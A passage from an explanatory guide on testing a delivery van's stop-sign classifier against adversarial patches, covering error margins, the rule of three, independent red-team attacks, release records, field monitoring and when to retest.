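B misses 54 of 600 patched stop signs, or 9%. The margin of error is 2.3 points, so even the lower end of the range, 6.7%, is above the 5% limit. B's good result in the pixel test did not predict this because B was trained to resist small changes to every pixel, while a patch makes large changes to a small part of the image. At the assumed rate of one patch per 10,000 signs, B would miss nine patched signs per million approaches, which is more than the five the company had agreed to accept.

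The company does not release B alone. It could retrain B with patched signs, but the retrained model would be a new candidate that needs new test signs, and its clean accuracy might have fallen below the minimum. Suppose the company trains ten versions that would each miss 6% of patched signs in the long run, and tests each on 600 patched signs. Each version has about a 17% chance of missing 5% or less by luck, so the chance that at least one does is about 85%. Requiring the whole margin of error to be below 5% makes a lucky pass much less likely, but repeated attempts on the same signs would weaken that protection too.

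Instead, the company adds a map of stop signs, and the van stops if the map shows a sign or the camera detects one. If the map contains 90% of the signs and attackers choose signs at random, the combined system misses 0.9% of patched signs. But attackers can choose temporary signs that are not on the map, and the system then misses 9% of them again. The company therefore restricts the vans to routes where it has confirmed every stop sign, and keeps them away from roadworks.

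The restricted system then needs its own closed-loop tests. These should count false stops as well as missed signs, because the map may list signs that no longer exist. Gupta and Passerone propose a common framework of datasets, metrics and protocols for testing vehicle vision, but only as a direction for future research, so for now each company has to write much of its own test plan.

### What 3,000 trials without a failure prove

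Suppose the restricted system makes 3,000 ordinary approaches and stops every time. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and the rule of three gives a quick estimate of how high it could be. With no failures in n independent trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence range is about:

3 ÷ n

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. For 3,000 trials, the bound is 0.1%, or one failure in 1,000. The 3 comes from the chance of no failures in n trials, which is (1 − p)ⁿ for a failure rate p. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly −ln(0.05) ÷ n, and −ln(0.05) is 2.996. As a check, a system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 5.0% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure.

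Under the rule, the company would need about three million approaches without a failure to support a claim of fewer than one failure per million approaches. A single failure in 3,000 raises the upper end of the range from 0.10% to about 0.16%.

The trials must be independent and resemble the conditions of use. If all 3,000 approaches took place on ten drives, and the weather on each drive determined whether the camera worked, the company would have closer to ten trials. Ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 26%. If it never rained during the trials, the result applies only to dry roads.

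The rule does not cover an attacker who adapts, because that attacker does not choose patches at random. Suppose one patch design in 100,000 defeats the system. A team that tries 3,000 random designs has only a 3% chance of finding such a design. If it finds none, the rule correctly gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate for random designs. But an attacker with a copy of the model can search for the harmful design, print it and use it on every sign. The system then fails on all of those signs, even though the test and the arithmetic were correct. Running three million random trials would not solve this, because the attacker would still not be choosing at random.

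### The independent attack

A team separate from the developers should therefore try to break the complete system. The team needs the model's parameters, the training method, the patches the company used in its tests, and the rule for combining the camera with the map. It should also be free to attack parts of the system other than the classifier. For example, it might falsify the van's position so that the map gives the stop signs for another street, then put a patch on the real sign.

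The company should agree in advance on the attackers' access and minimum effort, such as 200 hours of work, a set number of queries and ten days on a test track. The attackers' report should describe their best attack, even if it failed to meet the company's definition of success. For example, if a miss means that the model still hasn't detected a sign at 31 metres, a patch that hides the sign until the van is 35 metres away doesn't cause a miss, but it leaves little extra distance for braking on a wet road.

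If the attackers fail, the company has learned that 200 hours of work by that team were not enough. This result can't be converted into a failure rate. A better-equipped team might succeed, or the same team might succeed next year with a new method. The company should date the result and repeat the exercise when attack methods improve.

### The decision and its record

Someone with the authority to refuse has to make the release decision. The invented company has three choices for its vans: approve the system on the restricted routes, ask for more work, or reject it. It can't approve B on its own, because B failed a limit that the company set in advance. A manager who believes the 5% limit was too strict has to argue for changing it from the hazard, for example with better evidence on how often patches appear, and not from B's score.

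The record should describe the risk that remains in terms that an outsider can check:

- Which failures are known, such as B's 9% of missed signs under patches, and the range of each estimate.
- Which assumptions the limits depend on, such as one patched sign in 10,000.
- Which attacks nobody tested, and why.
- Which restrictions apply, and what stops a driver or dispatcher from ignoring them.
- Who accepted the remaining risk, and on what date the approval ends.

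A clinic's record would differ in its details but needs the same kinds of information. If the clinic's safety depends on a file-integrity check, the record should include how many scans skip the check when the server is down.

### Monitoring

Laboratory tests can't measure how often people put patches on signs. Talluri found that none of the nine sources in his review tracked attacks on deployed systems over time, and he notes that no academic laboratory does such monitoring at scale. The company's figure of one patched sign in 10,000 is therefore a guess until the company collects its own evidence.

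By the same rule of three, if inspectors check 30,000 randomly chosen stop signs and find no patches, the rate of patched signs is probably below one in 10,000 at that time. Inspections have to continue because a new attack could come the following week. If the rate rises above the assumed rate, the 5% limit no longer keeps missed signs within the accepted number, and the company has to restrict or stop the vans.

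Monitoring the classifier's own confidence is not enough, because a successful attack may leave it confident in a wrong answer. The company can also use the map, logging the place and time whenever a van passes a mapped stop sign that its camera did not see. Suppose the camera normally misses 1% of signs, and then 6 of 20 vans miss the same one. If the misses were independent, this would happen by chance about three times in 100 million. In practice, a branch or low sun could affect several vans at once, so the log is a reason to send an inspector but doesn't prove an attack.

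Someone must also be able to act on an alarm. The company should decide in advance how many unexplained misses will suspend a route, who can suspend it at night, and how quickly every van will receive the order. For products under the EU AI Act's post-market monitoring duty, the Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

### When to test again

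Test results apply only to the version of the system tested. Fine-tuning can remove the robustness a model gained from adversarial training, even if clean accuracy improves. The company should therefore repeat the clean test, the full attacks and the patch test after fine-tuning, using signs that were not used for fine-tuning. B is only one point above the minimum in the pixel test, so even a small loss would put it below.

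Engineers often round a network's parameters and internal values to eight bits to make it run faster. This compression can change the label the model assigns to an image near the decision boundary. It can also cause gradient masking, which makes gradient-based attacks a less reliable test of robustness. An evaluator should attack the original model, try the resulting images on the compressed one, and also run a query-only attack on the compressed model.

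A new camera can expose a system to different attacks. Gupta and Passerone describe GhostStripe, which uses flickering LEDs to create stripes in the image that people at the scene can't see. The attack depends on a rolling shutter, which records an image one row at a time. A camera that records all rows at once should not produce the stripes, and different row timing might make them easier or harder to create. The new camera's sharpness, colour processing and resolution can also affect ordinary errors, so the team should take new photographs with it instead of resizing the old ones.

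The company may also need to retest when nothing in the van has changed. If researchers publish a stronger attack, the company can run it on the stored model and the same test images, then check whether B still meets the minimum. New routes require new photographs and another check of the map.

Some changes to a deployed system have legal consequences. Under the European Union's amended rules, a high-risk system already on the market before the duties start is exempt unless its design changes significantly, in which case it must meet the full requirements, including a conformity assessment. A hospital supplier that plans to replace a standard model with a robust one after August 2028 should find out beforehand whether the replacement counts as a significant change. In the United States, a device manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for specified future changes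 and their tests, which avoids a new application for each change.

The company also needs to know that the model in each van is the one it tested. It can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested model file, store it with the results, and have each van check its installed file against that fingerprint at start-up. The check should also cover the software that prepares the camera images, because a change there can alter every input without changing the model file.
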